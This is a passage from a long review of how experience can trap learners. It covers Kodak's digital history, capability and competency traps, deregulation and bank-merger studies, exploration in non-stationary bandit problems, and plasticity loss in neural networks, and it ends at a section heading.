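Kodak worked on digital photography for decades before it went bankrupt in 2012, although the familiar story is that it built the first portable digital camera in 1975 and then ignored it to protect film. *Kodak’s Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022), which draws on internal documents, company reports and interviews with 27 people who had made or influenced the decisions, reports that Kodak was forecasting as early as 1978 that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s.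 From the early 1980s, Kodak spent a third of its research budget on digital technology. It brought out dozens of digital products, twice hired a chief executive from outside, and held the largest share of the US digital camera market in 2004 and 2005.

The familiar account of Kodak is partly right about 1975, when managers did worry that digital cameras would reduce film sales. They also thought the camera was expensive, its pictures were poor, and few people would want to look at photographs on a television. These doubts were reasonable, since a mass market for digital cameras did not appear until the late 1990s. Vinokurova and Kapoor conclude there is little evidence of inertia over the whole period, because Kodak kept investing despite its worry about film sales.

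They put more weight on how profitable film was. Its profits set a standard that no new business could meet, and film sales kept growing in the 1990s while digital products lost money. George Fisher, who became chief executive in 1993, expected the digital business to start breaking even in 1997, but it lost $440 million that year. Managers could not tell whether they had the wrong product or were too early.

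Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, agrees that management saw the change coming. Shih (2016), in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*, attributes more of the decline to the technology. To make colour film, Kodak coated a fast-moving plastic sheet with up to 24 layers of chemicals in the dark, and only two competitors could seriously challenge it. But a good engineer could build a digital camera from parts anyone could buy, so Kodak's skill in making film was worth little in the digital business, where margins were thin. The film factories also became harder to run economically as volumes fell, and at one point a year's sales of one type of film were smaller than a single production batch.

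Shih does identify one important misreading by management, which did not fully recognize what digital imaging would do to photo printing. Vinokurova and Kapoor's history supports this. In 2007 Kodak began selling inkjet printers to consumers, partly because industry forecasters expected people to print more of their digital pictures. It ran short of cash while paying for this business and closing film factories.

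Accounts of Kodak's copier business also differ. Kodak launched a very good office copier in the mid-1970s but never built the national sales and service organization it needed to challenge Xerox. This was partly because Kodak was used to selling goods through dealers, while copier companies leased expensive machines and charged by the copy. In 2022 Vinokurova and Kapoor called this failure perhaps the closest match to inertia in Kodak's history. In *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (2025), they instead attribute the copier business's poor returns to intense competition. Both explanations may be true, and one company's history gives no good way to tell how much each mattered.

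Former Kodak managers, including Shih, have an interest in saying that Kodak foresaw the change, but documents from the time also support the claim, so it is fairly secure. The reasons Kodak failed are much less certain. Fujifilm, its main rival in film, spent a similar share of its sales on research and survived. Shih attributes Fujifilm's survival to its success in applying its skills in chemistry and coating to other products. Kodak had tried something similar in 1988, when it paid $5.1 billion for the drug company Sterling, hoping to turn its knowledge of chemicals into medicines. The purchase left Kodak with expensive debt, and it sold the drug business within eight years.

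Kodak as a whole does not fit the definition of a competency trap. It had more experience with digital photography than most of its rivals, and probably no digital business open to it could have replaced the profits from film. Its search for new businesses looks more like Levinthal and March's failure trap, because film's profits set such a high target for new ventures. Kodak's copier business is a better candidate for a competency trap, because the company's success in selling through dealers may have kept it from learning to lease and service machines.

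### Capability traps: no time to improve

A firm can also stop learning because it is struggling. Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, call it a capability trap when people meet their targets by cutting back on maintenance and learning. Their process then deteriorates, so they need even more time to meet the same targets.

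Suppose a team has 40 hours a week. It spends 35 of them making one unit an hour and the other five on upkeep, which is just enough to keep the process from getting worse. Each hour of upkeep it skips lowers its output per hour by 1% from the next week on. Managers ask for 38 units, so the team moves three hours from upkeep to production and delivers them. In the second week, the same output takes 39.2 hours. In the third, the team spends all 40 hours on production and makes only 37.2 units. By the fifth, it makes 33.6, fewer than the 35 it made before managers raised the target.

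Output rose when the managers applied pressure, so they can easily and wrongly conclude that the team had not been working hard enough. The later fall then looks like further evidence of low effort. Repenning and Sterman argue that managers tend to blame the workers rather than the process, and that the results they see then seem to confirm this judgment. They respond with closer supervision, which leaves people even less room to improve the process.

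This differs from a competency trap because the learner is getting worse at its current procedure, and poor results keep it from improving. The two can occur in the same organization. Repenning and Sterman studied two improvement programmes in the electronic components division of a US carmaker, which they chose because one had succeeded dramatically and the other had failed. The same executive led both. The failed programme was meant to raise product development throughput by 50% in two years, and it missed most of its objectives.

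The successful programme changed how the division's factories handled unfinished parts. Supervisors had kept large stocks of them between machines, so a breakdown at one machine would not stop the next. The division judged supervisors largely on labour productivity, which gave them a strong reason to keep everyone busy. Many materials managers knew the stocks were expensive and delayed the discovery of defects. But whenever they reduced the stocks, shortages stopped the machines, and plant managers demanded the stocks back.

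A new manufacturing manager, recruited from an electronics firm, instead measured how long parts spent in the factory. One product took 18 days, and the factory added value to it for only 0.5% of that time, about two hours. Plants began tracking these figures and removing the causes of delay. Between 1988 and 1995 the average time fell from about fifteen days to less than one, while quality and profits rose. The division also freed so much floor space that it no longer needed two of five planned factories.

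The carmaker's old stock policy fits the strict definition of a competency trap better than the other cases do. The policy did well on the measure used to judge supervisors, and each short trial of the alternative went badly, so nobody practised running a factory with small stocks for long enough to make it work. No new technology or competitor had made the old policy obsolete. The way supervisors were judged strengthened the trap, but the later results show that a better procedure had been available.

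## How often do established firms lose, and does past success predict it?

Perini (2024) mentions "countless examples" of organizations whose success may have led to their downfall. Even many such examples can't show that success makes collapse more likely, because writers on management picked these organizations after they had collapsed.

Suppose an abrupt change hits 100 successful firms and 100 mediocre ones, and 20 of the successful firms and 40 of the mediocre ones fail. The successful firms were half as likely to fail. But they were also famous, so historians write about the 20 that failed, and every case they describe is a failure after great success. Polaroid and Kodak are well documented for much the same reason.

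Explanations of failure have the same weakness. Probst and Raisch attribute most of the company crises they describe to excessively fast growth and change, overly powerful managers and an excessive culture of success. They attribute other failures to too little of the same things. To know whether any of these traits is dangerous, we would need to know how common it is among firms that never had a crisis.

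Failure is also common whatever a firm's history. *The Red Queen, Success Bias, and Organizational Inertia* (Barnett and Pontikes, 2008) uses data on 2,602 firms that made general-purpose computers in the United States. Only 412 were still making them in 1994, although larger companies had bought some of the others. In an industry like this, a list of leading firms that failed could be long even if success made firms less likely to fail. A better test is to follow many firms through the same change and check whether the more successful ones did worse.

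### Airlines and trucking firms after deregulation

Audia, Locke and Smith (2000), in *The Paradox of Success*, ran this test in two American industries where the rules changed abruptly. From 1938, a federal board controlled which airlines could enter or leave the industry and what they could charge. Those controls ended in October 1978, and a similar reform deregulated trucking in 1980. Airlines had competed mainly by adding flights on existing routes and improving service. After deregulation, they could route passengers through hubs, offer cheap flights with few services, or concentrate on customers who would pay more.

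The researchers followed 25 airlines and 125 trucking firms for five years before and five years after deregulation. They measured success by return on sales (profit as a share of revenue) relative to the industry median. They measured persistence by how little a firm's strategy varied in the five years after deregulation, using seven indicators such as an airline's marketing expenses per mile or a trucking firm's average length of haul.

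In both industries, firms that had been more successful changed less, and firms that changed less suffered larger declines in performance. The pattern was strong among airlines and weak among trucking firms:

| | Airlines | Trucking firms |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of past success on persistence | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Effect of persistence on the change in performance | −0.82 | −0.13 |
| Extra variation in the change in performance that persistence explains | 39% | 2% |

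An airline whose past success was one standard deviation higher was 0.83 standard deviations more persistent, after controlling for its size, the diversity of its business and any change of chief executive. Among trucking firms, the effect was −0.13 standard deviations, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The link between persistence and decline is weaker than the table suggests. Five years of good results usually include some luck, which seldom lasts, so the best firms would have tended to decline even under the old rules. Those firms were also the persistent ones, which would make persistence look harmful even if it had no effect. Audia and colleagues did not control for past success when estimating persistence's effect on performance, but their published correlations allow a rough correction. Among firms with the same past success, the effect shrinks to about −0.3 for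 airlines and almost to zero for trucking firms.

Successful firms can decline more than others and still outperform them. The published figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.5 between a trucking firm's performance before and after deregulation, so the better firms mostly stayed ahead. For airlines the correlation is only about 0.1, so past success barely predicted later results, but it wasn't a handicap. In the terms used for AI agents, the successful firms had a larger adaptation gap, but that doesn't establish how they would have done in a novice comparison.

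The sample included only airlines that held a certificate throughout the ten years and trucking firms with data for at least nine of them. It therefore excluded firms that entered after deregulation and most of those that failed. Leaving out the failures could bias the result in either direction. The study understates the harm from persistence if firms went bankrupt after keeping their old strategies, but it understates the risk of change if they went bankrupt after trying drastic new ones.

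The measure of persistence is also flawed, because it records how steady a firm's strategy was after deregulation without comparing it with the firm's earlier strategy. An airline that immediately switched to a good new strategy and kept it would count as persistent.

Other studies that Audia and colleagues review support parts of the argument. Among 450 California hospitals, high performers reoriented their strategies less often. Railroads that kept their old strategies after deregulation did worse than railroads that changed, and savings and loan associations showed a similar pattern after a radical change in their environment. But the hospital study did not measure persistence after a single abrupt change, and the other two did not test whether past success had caused the persistence.

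### Success in a simulated phone company

Audia and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 168 final-year students each managed a simulated mobile phone company for 13 rounds. Each company started with 7% of its regional market, and the goal was 25%. The researchers gave some players, chosen at random, more detailed advice about which strategies would work, and those players became more successful.

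For the first eight rounds the market grew quickly, and players gained share by buying licences and network capacity and spending more and more on salespeople and advertising. The government then removed the barriers between regions, and growth slowed. Price cuts and alliances now worked best, while extra salespeople and advertising brought in few new customers. The game had warned players several times that deregulation was likely and had announced it officially one round ahead.

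The more successful players still kept increasing their spending on the old strategy (an effect of 0.40 standard deviations), and players who did so lost more profit (−0.74). Some of that loss occurred simply because spending that attracts few customers reduces profit directly.

Players who were more aware of the government's decision were no less persistent than the others, so not noticing the change doesn't explain the result. Similarly, the calendar agent wrote "attendees" even though the current definition was in its context.

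Success affected whom players listened to. Successful players were also more satisfied, more confident in the old strategy and more ambitious, and those with higher goals were more persistent. This casts some doubt on Levinthal and March's view that quickly rising targets can free a learner from a competency trap, because a higher target may just make the learner pursue the strategy it already believes in more persistently.

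Players could also pay for information, including advice from executives who had supported their character's judgment and from others who had questioned it. Successful players bought about as much information as other players, but less of it came from the critics. Counting only how often players searched for information would therefore have missed this difference.

Random assignment makes this the clearest evidence in the study that a learner's history can cause persistence. But the researchers assigned advice, which then led to success. The successful players had received detailed tips favouring the old strategy and then seen them work, so the experiment can't separate the effect of success from the effect of trusting a good adviser. The overall effect on performance was also small. Success had a correlation of −0.19 with the later change in profit, so it accounts for about 4% of the variation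 in that change between players.

### Recent and distant experience

A firm's experience includes lessons from last year and lessons from decades ago, which may have opposite effects. Barnett and Pontikes separate the two by counting the rivals that a firm faced in each past year. A year's rivals count as recent experience with a weight of

1/√δ,

where δ is the number of years since then, and the remainder counts as distant experience. If a firm faced 100 rivals in every year, last year adds 100 to its recent experience and nothing to its distant experience. The year four years back adds 50 to each, and the year 25 years back adds 20 and 80. The model then estimates how each total affects the firm's rate of failure. If distant experience raises the rate, that is a sign of a competency trap, because lessons that once kept the firm alive are now doing it harm.

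Estimates for Illinois banks show this pattern. Banks that had faced competition recently were less likely to fail, whereas competition longer ago made failure more likely. Unlike the deregulation study, these estimates include the banks that failed. But the banks' lessons went out of date gradually, so the estimates are weaker evidence about abrupt change.

Barnett and Pontikes applied the same reasoning to midrange computer makers that moved into microcomputers. They argued that surviving competition makes a firm fit for its own market, but that its managers may take survival as proof that it can succeed elsewhere. They found that firms that had survived more competition in the old market were more likely to enter the new one, and that this history made the move more dangerous.

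Success led the computer makers to change too much, whereas it had led airlines and phone companies to change too little. In both cases, managers may have overestimated how much their old strengths would help them. A test for stubborn repetition alone would miss the computer makers' mistake.

AcaWiki's *Aging, obsolescence, and organizational innovation* summarizes Sørensen and Stuart's study of semiconductor and biotechnology firms. Older firms produced more patents than younger firms of the same size, but they also became more entrenched in particular areas, which Sørensen and Stuart tested for by looking at patents that cite the firm's own earlier patents. They argue that in fast-moving industries, this entrenchment leaves a firm out of step with what its environment demands. However, a firm that cites its own work has not necessarily chosen badly, since specialists can do very well. The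 study is therefore stronger evidence that experience narrows a firm's search than that this narrowing harms the firm.

### When confidence outgrows competence

Managers can also learn too much or too little from their record when they can't tell how well they did. Zollo (2005), in *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, studied this in bank mergers. An absorbed bank no longer has separate accounts, so its new owner has trouble judging whether the purchase paid off. Managers may then treat their number of completed mergers as a measure of their skill. Zollo uses the term "confidence trap" for cases where experience raises confidence faster than competence.

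Banc One had a lot of experience moving acquired banks onto its computer systems. When it bought a Colorado bank that was already changing systems, it tried to complete that change and the conversion to its own systems at the same time. A long period of instability followed. Intel's managers, by contrast, aren't sure what makes a good chip factory work, so when they build a new one they copy everything from an existing one, including the colour of the walls.

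Zollo surveyed the largest American bank holding companies and analysed 167 acquisitions by 29 of them. Managers rated each of their past acquisitions on a five-point scale from "many problems" to "great". Zollo measured actual performance by the return on the buyer's shares over the next three years, compared with the shares of similar companies. The ratings and the returns were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06.

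Banks that considered a larger share of their earlier acquisitions successful did worse after the next one. A share one standard deviation higher went with a three-year return about 21 percentage points lower. Some of this could again be earlier good luck not lasting, so Zollo also tested whether the effect grew with experience, and it did. The difference was 14 points for a bank with an average history of about 11 acquisitions and 32 points for one with about 21. The number of past acquisitions had no clear effect by itself. The published version, *Superstitious learning in strategic events* (Zollo, 2009), reports the same pattern.

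The effect is large, but the evidence for it is weaker than a sample of 167 acquisitions implies. The same few banks made many of the acquisitions, and when a bank bought several others within three years, the results for each purchase include much the same share returns. A bank's shares may also have fallen for reasons unrelated to any merger. Zollo also did not compare the banks before and after an abrupt change. The result concerns a task on which feedback is always poor, so it is most relevant to agents that face silent changes.

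### Changes that established firms survived

In 1986 Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson distinguished competence-enhancing changes, which build on what firms already know, from competence-destroying changes, which make much of that knowledge useless. For the claims office, a faster version of its current software would be competence-enhancing, while software that settled claims without clerks would be competence-destroying. Tushman and Anderson found that in the cement, airline and minicomputer industries, established firms mostly introduced competence-enhancing changes, while newcomers mostly introduced competence-destroying ones.

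The distinction between competence-enhancing and competence-destroying changes explains a lot, but it is easier to apply with hindsight. The photolithography firms that Henderson and Clark studied would have had good reason to expect a competence-enhancing change, because the parts of the new machines were familiar. The reasoning can also become circular if someone labels a change competence-destroying because the established firms lost.

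A firm can survive even a competence-destroying change if it owns something else that customers need. In 1997 Mary Tripsas published a history of the typesetting industry, which moved from machines that cast letters in hot metal to machines based on photography and later on digital technology and lasers. Three times, new technology made the established firms' technical skills obsolete, and their first machines using it tended to be worse than newcomers' machines. Yet newcomers displaced them only once. Printers wanted particular typefaces, and the established firms owned large libraries of them, an example of what economists call complementary assets.

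The typesetter firms kept their customers while making inferior machines, and a firm that adapts skilfully may still fail because it lacks the assets it needs. Whether a firm survives is therefore a poor measure of how well it learned.

Established firms also produce more radical innovations than their reputation suggests. In 2000 Rajesh Chandy and Gerard Tellis studied who introduced 64 radical innovations in consumer durables and office products. Newcomers had led before the Second World War, but established firms introduced most of the later ones. This count helps balance the famous failures, but it doesn't show how likely a typical established firm is to introduce a radical innovation, because it leaves out those that never did.

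In 2015 Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh did a similar check of Christensen's account of incumbents that listened too closely to their customers. They asked experts whether the incumbents in 77 cases from his books had been steadily improving their products, had gone beyond what customers needed, could have responded to the new technology, and had failed because of it. Only seven cases met all four conditions. Some incumbents in the other 70 cases also failed, but the causes were more varied than in Christensen's theory.

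Even disk drives, Christensen's main example, are a mixed case. Drive makers with experience in earlier markets were more likely to enter new ones, and that experience was more valuable to them if they did. Igami later estimated that incumbents' reluctance to undercut sales of their old products explains at least 57% of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants. The incumbents had a substantial cost advantage in innovating.

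### Where experience helped and where it hurt

How often established firms lose depends on the change and on what counts as losing, so a single rate would mean little. There is better evidence on when experience helps or hurts. It helped most when the old knowledge was still useful in the new situation, as in Tushman and Anderson's competence-enhancing changes, and when the experience was recent, as among the Illinois banks. It did the most harm when the old knowledge had lost its value and this wasn't obvious. The amount of experience seems to matter less than whether it still applies, which a firm often can't tell from its past success.

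In the bank mergers, perceived success did less harm at banks whose past acquisitions had been more varied, including both profitable and unprofitable targets. It also did less harm at banks that had written down what they knew in checklists, manuals and planning models. The average bank had about five such tools, and the harm disappeared for a bank with eight or nine and an otherwise average history.

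Zollo argues that writing a manual forces managers to spell out why they think something worked, which exposes weak assumptions. Another possible explanation is that careful banks are more likely to write manuals. The banks' results resemble those of the household agents that gained from short general lessons but not from raw logs. But manuals preserve mistaken lessons as well as correct ones, and none of these banks had to use its manuals after the rules of merging suddenly changed.

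## How much exploration does a changing environment call for?

Experience harmed firms most when it had gone out of date without their noticing. How soon a learner notices depends on how it weighs past results and how often it tries alternatives. We can analyze both exactly with a simple mathematical model, the multi-armed bandit.

The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In each round, a learner picks one of several options with unknown average payoffs, and it observes the payoff of that option only. Its *regret* is the total it loses by not always picking the best option:

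*R* = Σₜ (*b*ₜ − *c*ₜ),

where *b*ₜ is the average payoff of the best option in round *t*, and *c*ₜ is that of the option the learner picked. A learner that spends 20 rounds on an option paying 0.5 while another pays 0.8 has a regret of 6. Unlike the procedures in the earlier example, the options in a standard bandit don't improve with practice, so a learner gets stuck only because of what it believes about them.

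### How a long record delays a switch

Suppose option A has paid 0.8 in each of *n* rounds and then drops to 0.3 for good. Option B pays 0.5, and the learner knows this. The learner estimates A's payoff by averaging everything A has ever paid, and it always picks the option with the higher estimate. After *m* rounds at the new payoff, its estimate for A is

(0.8*n* + 0.3*m*) / (*n* + *m*),

which falls below 0.5 only when *m* exceeds 1.5*n*. After 100 good rounds, the learner needs more than 150 bad ones before it switches, and loses about 30 in payoff. After 1,000 good rounds, it needs more than 1,500 and loses about 300. It has recorded every result correctly, but most of its record describes A as it used to be.

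Another learner moves its estimate 10% of the way toward each new result. After *m* bad rounds, its estimate is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9ᵐ, which falls below 0.5 in the ninth bad round, no matter how long A's good run lasted.

The faster learner is more likely to abandon a good option when results are noisy. Suppose A never changes, but yields 1 with a probability of 80% and nothing otherwise. If the 10% learner's estimate of A is 0.8, five failures in a row will push it below 0.5. Such a run takes about 3,900 rounds on average to occur, and other unlucky sequences have the same effect. The learner then moves to B and never returns to A, which is the hot stove effect again. After 1,000 rounds, the same five failures would lower the averaging learner's estimate only from 0.8 to about 0.796.

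Both learners eventually respond to a drop in A, because they keep using it. But if A still yields 0.8 and B improves from 0.5 to 0.9, neither learner detects the change. Their estimate for B stays at 0.5, and they indefinitely get 0.1 less per round than B would yield. They would also miss a silent drop in A, like the one in the calendar service.

Suppose instead that both learners try B in one round out of 20. While B is worse, this lowers each learner's total payoff by 15 per 1,000 rounds. Once B improves, the 10% learner needs 14 tries to rank it above A, or about 280 rounds. An averaging learner that had tried B 20 times before the change would need more than 60 new tries, or about 1,200 rounds. Exploration lets both learners detect the change, but old evidence delays their response.

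### The price of doing well in a stable world

A learner that knows its world is stable can explore less over time. Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods do roughly this by picking the option with the highest plausible payoff, calculated as the option's average payoff so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the learner tries that option more. In a stable world, their regret over *T* rounds grows only in proportion to log *T*.

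Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved that such low regret has a price. If a method's regret in a stable world is *R*, then there is a similar world with two abrupt changes where its regret is at least

*C* × *T*/*R*,

where *C* depends on the payoffs but not on *T*. The theorem leaves out methods that try the poorest option almost never or almost constantly, but these do badly in one of the two worlds anyway.

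The proof divides the *T* rounds into blocks and makes the worst option the best one during a single block. A method with low regret in the stable world rarely tries that option. If it tries the option only 10 times in 10,000 rounds, for example, the tries are about 1,000 rounds apart, and it can easily miss an improvement that lasts several hundred rounds.

With a million rounds, log *T* is about 14. Leaving out constants, a method with a regret of 14 in the stable world could have a regret of about 72,000 in the changed one. No method can keep both regrets below the order of √*T*, so a method that balances the two risks has a regret of at least about 1,000 in each world. These figures are for the worst case, in which the option that changes is one the method has rarely tried.

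Garivier and Moulines also ran a simulation of 10,000 rounds in which one option's chance of success rose from 40% to 90% in round 3,000 and fell back to 40% in round 5,000. Standard UCB found the improvement very quickly, because it had tried that option so few times that its estimate was still uncertain. After the fall, it took a very long time to return to the best remaining option, which succeeded half the time. Based on averages alone, an option that had succeeded 90% of the time for 2,000 rounds would need about 8,000 more rounds at 40% before its average dropped to 50%.

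Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* that, in practice, a learner has to keep trying every option, even ones that are clearly underperforming. They describe two exceptions in which a learner can do without forced exploration and still achieve regret of order log *T* on some problems. One is when all options change at the same time, since the learner can detect the change from the option it is already using. The other is when options can only get worse, since there are no hidden improvements to miss.

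### Many small changes

The bound of Garivier and Moulines applies to a few abrupt changes. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, instead limit the total amount of change, *V*. To calculate it, they take the largest change in any option's average payoff from each round to the next, and add these up. With *K* options, the best regret that any method can guarantee is of the order

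(*KV*)^(1/3) × *T*^(2/3),

apart from a factor that depends on the logarithm of *K*.

The hardest case under this limit is a series of small changes. For example, a million rounds could be divided into 100 blocks of 10,000, with a randomly chosen option better than the rest by 0.01 in each block. With noisy payoffs, a learner needs about 10,000 tries to detect a difference that small, so each block ends about when the learner identifies the best option. The learner loses about 100 per block, or 10,000 in total, which is *T*^(2/3), even though the total change *V* is only about 1.

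When the number of abrupt changes is fixed, methods that know this number can keep regret close to the order of √*T*, or about 1,000 in a million rounds. A regime change is an example of this easier case. But if *V* grows in proportion to *T*, so does regret, and no method can close the gap between its average payoff and the best available.

Besbes and colleagues describe a tension between remembering and forgetting. Using more past results reduces the effect of noise but increases the risk that the results are out of date. Their method discards all past results at regular intervals and starts again.

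### Forgetting on a schedule

*Discounting* gives each past result less weight as it ages. With a discount factor of 0.9, a result from 22 rounds ago counts about a tenth as much as a new one. A *sliding window* counts results from the last τ rounds fully and ignores the rest. Wei and Srivastava (2021) proved in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* that when the total amount of change is limited, UCB methods with discounting, a sliding window or regular restarts all keep worst-case regret growing at the slowest possible rate.

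Forgetting also makes these methods explore. If a UCB method has not tried an option within the window, it has no record of the option and must try it again. With discounting, the bonus for a neglected option grows until the method tries it again. The 10% learner also forgets old results from A, but it has no such bonus, so it never rechecks B.

Even in a stable world, these methods keep discarding good evidence and retrying poor options to replace it, as a change detector does after a false alarm. For a sliding window of τ rounds, Garivier and Moulines bound the number of wrong choices over *T* rounds by a sum that includes two terms. One is proportional to (*T* log τ)/τ and reflects this relearning. The other is τ rounds per change, the time it takes for the old results to leave the window. A longer window therefore reduces relearning but keeps outdated results in use for longer after a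 change. With two changes in 10,000 rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, the window they recommend is about 430 rounds. Calculating it requires an advance estimate of the number of changes. If that estimate is zero, the best window is the learner's entire history.

*Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) shows that exploration without forgetting can fail badly. In its example, option A always gives a reward of 0.5, while option B gives 0 in the first half of the rounds and 1 in the second. The learner picks an option at random in a fixed share of rounds, and otherwise picks the one with the higher average reward over its whole history. B's average can't exceed 0.5 until its ones outnumber its zeros. But random exploration produces about as many zeros before the change as ones after it, so the learner has roughly an even chance of never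 switching to B. More exploration doesn't solve this, because it adds zeros as well as ones. Regret is at least *T*/8 at any rate of exploration, where *T* is the number of rounds.

Mendelson and Tadmor also prove that for any window length, there is a world with at most one change in which standard sliding-window UCB has regret of at least the order of *T*^(2/3), although other methods achieve about √*T* in all worlds with at most one change. A short window discards too much data in a stable world with small differences between options, while a long one can keep the method on the wrong option after a change. Garivier and Moulines found a better rate because they held the differences between options fixed, whereas Mendelson and Tadmor choose the differences based on the window length.

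### Detecting changes

A learner can also keep its full record until something suggests that the world has changed. Besson and colleagues describe one detector that splits an option's recent results into an older and a newer half and compares their averages. If the averages differ by more than a set threshold, the learner discards its records for all options and starts again.

Suppose the detector uses the last 100 results of an option that succeeds 80% of the time. With a threshold of 0.25, each check has about a 0.2% chance of raising a false alarm. If the success rate drops to 30%, the expected difference reaches the threshold after 25 new results. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 cuts this to 15 results but raises the chance of a false alarm to about 6%. After a false alarm, the learner discards a good record and has to rebuild it by trying poor options again. Some detectors limit this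 loss by resetting only the option that seems to have changed.

A detector also can't notice a change in an option that the learner never tries, so these methods usually add forced exploration. *A Near-Optimal Change-Detection Based Algorithm for Piecewise-Stationary Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2019) attributes the regret that such a method accumulates even when nothing changes to false alarms, forced exploration and ordinary exploration.

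Smaller changes take much more exploration to find. AdSwitch, another method that Besson and colleagues describe, checks for a change of size Δ by trying an option about 1/Δ² times in a row, so finding a change half as large takes four times as many tries. AdSwitch doesn't need to know how many changes to expect, which removes one practical obstacle. But *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) points out that guarantees for detection methods typically assume the changes are detectable.

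Detecting a change requires the least exploration when ordinary use reveals it. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) studies a control system of this kind. When the controller works well, the system's output should contain only random noise, so the method can watch for extra variation as a sign of change without experimenting. Error messages give an AI agent a similar advantage. An agent may also be able to learn about an option by reading documentation, without using it, which the bandit model doesn't allow. Exploration could then reduce performance much less than these results suggest, provided that the agent reads the documentation and acts on it.

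### When discoveries expire too soon

Change can be a reason to explore more, but frequent change also shortens the useful life of whatever exploration finds. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) gives an extreme example with two coins, where heads pays a dollar. One coin lands heads 99% of the time. The other is equally likely to be a coin that always lands heads or one that always lands tails, but each round there is a 99% chance that it has been replaced with a new coin, which is again equally likely to be either type. After it lands heads, the chance of heads in the next round is only 50.5%, so learning which type it was is almost worthless.

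A learner that ignores the second coin earns 99 cents per round. Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each option with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best, keeps trying the second coin and earns at most 75 cents. It earns less even when its beliefs about the coins are accurate, because it gives up earnings for information without accounting for how long the information will stay useful.

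Posen and Levinthal's *Chasing a Moving Target* (2012) makes the same argument about organizations. In its simulations, 25,000 organizations each chose among ten options in each of 500 periods. Each success earned 1 and each failure lost 1. An organization judged each option by the average of all its past results with that option, and a setting determined how strongly it favoured the one that seemed best. Every period had a fixed chance of a shock, and when one occurred, each option had a 50% chance of getting a new, randomly drawn success rate.

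In a stable world, a moderate amount of exploration worked best and led to success in 78% of periods. When shocks were rare, somewhat more exploration worked best. Once shocks occurred in more than about 1% of periods, the best amount began to fall. At a 1% chance of a shock per period, an option keeps its success rate for 200 periods on average, which leaves plenty of time to benefit from a discovery. At 8%, it keeps that rate for only 25 periods, and at 32%, for about six.

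This seems to conflict with the theory of worst-case regret, where more changes call for more frequent testing. Besson and colleagues suggest trying each option about once every √(*KT*/*N*) rounds, where *N* is the number of changes. For ten options and 10,000 rounds, leaving out constants, this gives:

| Number of changes | Rounds between tests of each option | Share of rounds spent testing |
|---|---|---|
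| 1 | 316 | 3% |
| 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 100 | 32 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100% |

With 1,000 changes, the learner would spend all its time testing and none using what it had found. The rule is meant to limit regret in the worst case, but with that many changes it guarantees nothing, because regret may be as large as *T*. Posen and Levinthal ask what earns most on average, so in their model a learner can do better by no longer trying to keep up with the changes. When a single regime change follows a long stable period, both approaches favour some continued exploration.

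Posen and Levinthal also found that the direction of change affects how much organizations explore, even when their strategy stays the same. When shocks left the average option as good as before, an organization's favourites looked worse and its beliefs about the options became more alike, so it switched more often. Organizations switched less when shocks improved the options on average. Their favourite option did better, and they took this as evidence for that option without noticing that the others had improved too. Posen and Levinthal call this an inaction bias, and organizations in their simulations needed a more exploratory strategy to overcome it. The bias closely resembles Levitt and March's superstitious learning.

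The model's main weakness is that its organizations never forget. In *Pack Light on the Move*, LiCalzi and Marchiori (2014) reran it for 5,000 periods. In a stable world, the original learner earned an average of 0.61 per period at a moderate exploration setting. With a shock only once every 200 periods on average, it earned about 0.2, and with very frequent shocks it earned roughly nothing, no better than choosing at random.

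LiCalzi and Marchiori then let the learner discard old evidence. Once it had at least 30 results for the option it was using, it compared the older half with the newer half. The more they differed, the more likely it was to delete the older half. A second version also reset its beliefs about options it had not tried since the last deletion, in case these had improved. Both versions clearly outperformed the original whenever shocks were possible, and the second did best in the long run. In a stable world, the second version still earned 0.60 at the same setting, so discarding evidence barely reduced its earnings there.

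Posen and Levinthal's main conclusion still held after this correction. Among worlds that changed at all, the best long-run exploration setting fell as shocks became more frequent. But forgetting reduced the need for deliberate exploration. In the stable world, the best long-run setting was 0.48 for the original learner and 0.24 for the one that reset its neglected options, because the resets already sent it back to options it had given up on.

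## Do neural networks lose the ability to learn as training goes on?

After long training, some neural networks improve less on a new task than they would have earlier, even with the same amount of new data. Researchers call this plasticity loss. The learners in bandit models may be slow to notice a change, but they never get worse at learning from a new result.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2024) distinguishes loss of plasticity from catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a network learns French and then Vietnamese. It is forgetting if its French gets worse while it learns Vietnamese, and it has lost plasticity if it learns Vietnamese less well than it would have before learning French. Preventing forgetting can worsen the loss of plasticity, because holding the weights still to protect old skills makes new ones harder to learn.

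Plasticity loss is also distinct from a competency trap. A learner in a trap gets too little experience with a better procedure, whereas a network that has lost plasticity gets the experience but learns poorly from it. Plasticity loss also doesn't require earlier success, since networks can lose plasticity while memorizing random labels.

There is no single measure of plasticity. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, list studies that use the speed of learning, the performance after a fixed amount of training, or the performance relative to a network with random weights, which is a novice comparison. Their own measure is the share of its error that a network removes in *k* training steps,

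(*L*₀ − *L*ₖ) / *L*₀,

where *L* is the network's loss, a measure of its error on the new task. A network whose loss falls from 4 to 2 scores 0.5. One whose loss falls from 0.4 to 0.1 scores 0.75, so the measure doesn't penalize an experienced network for starting ahead.

### What may go wrong inside the network

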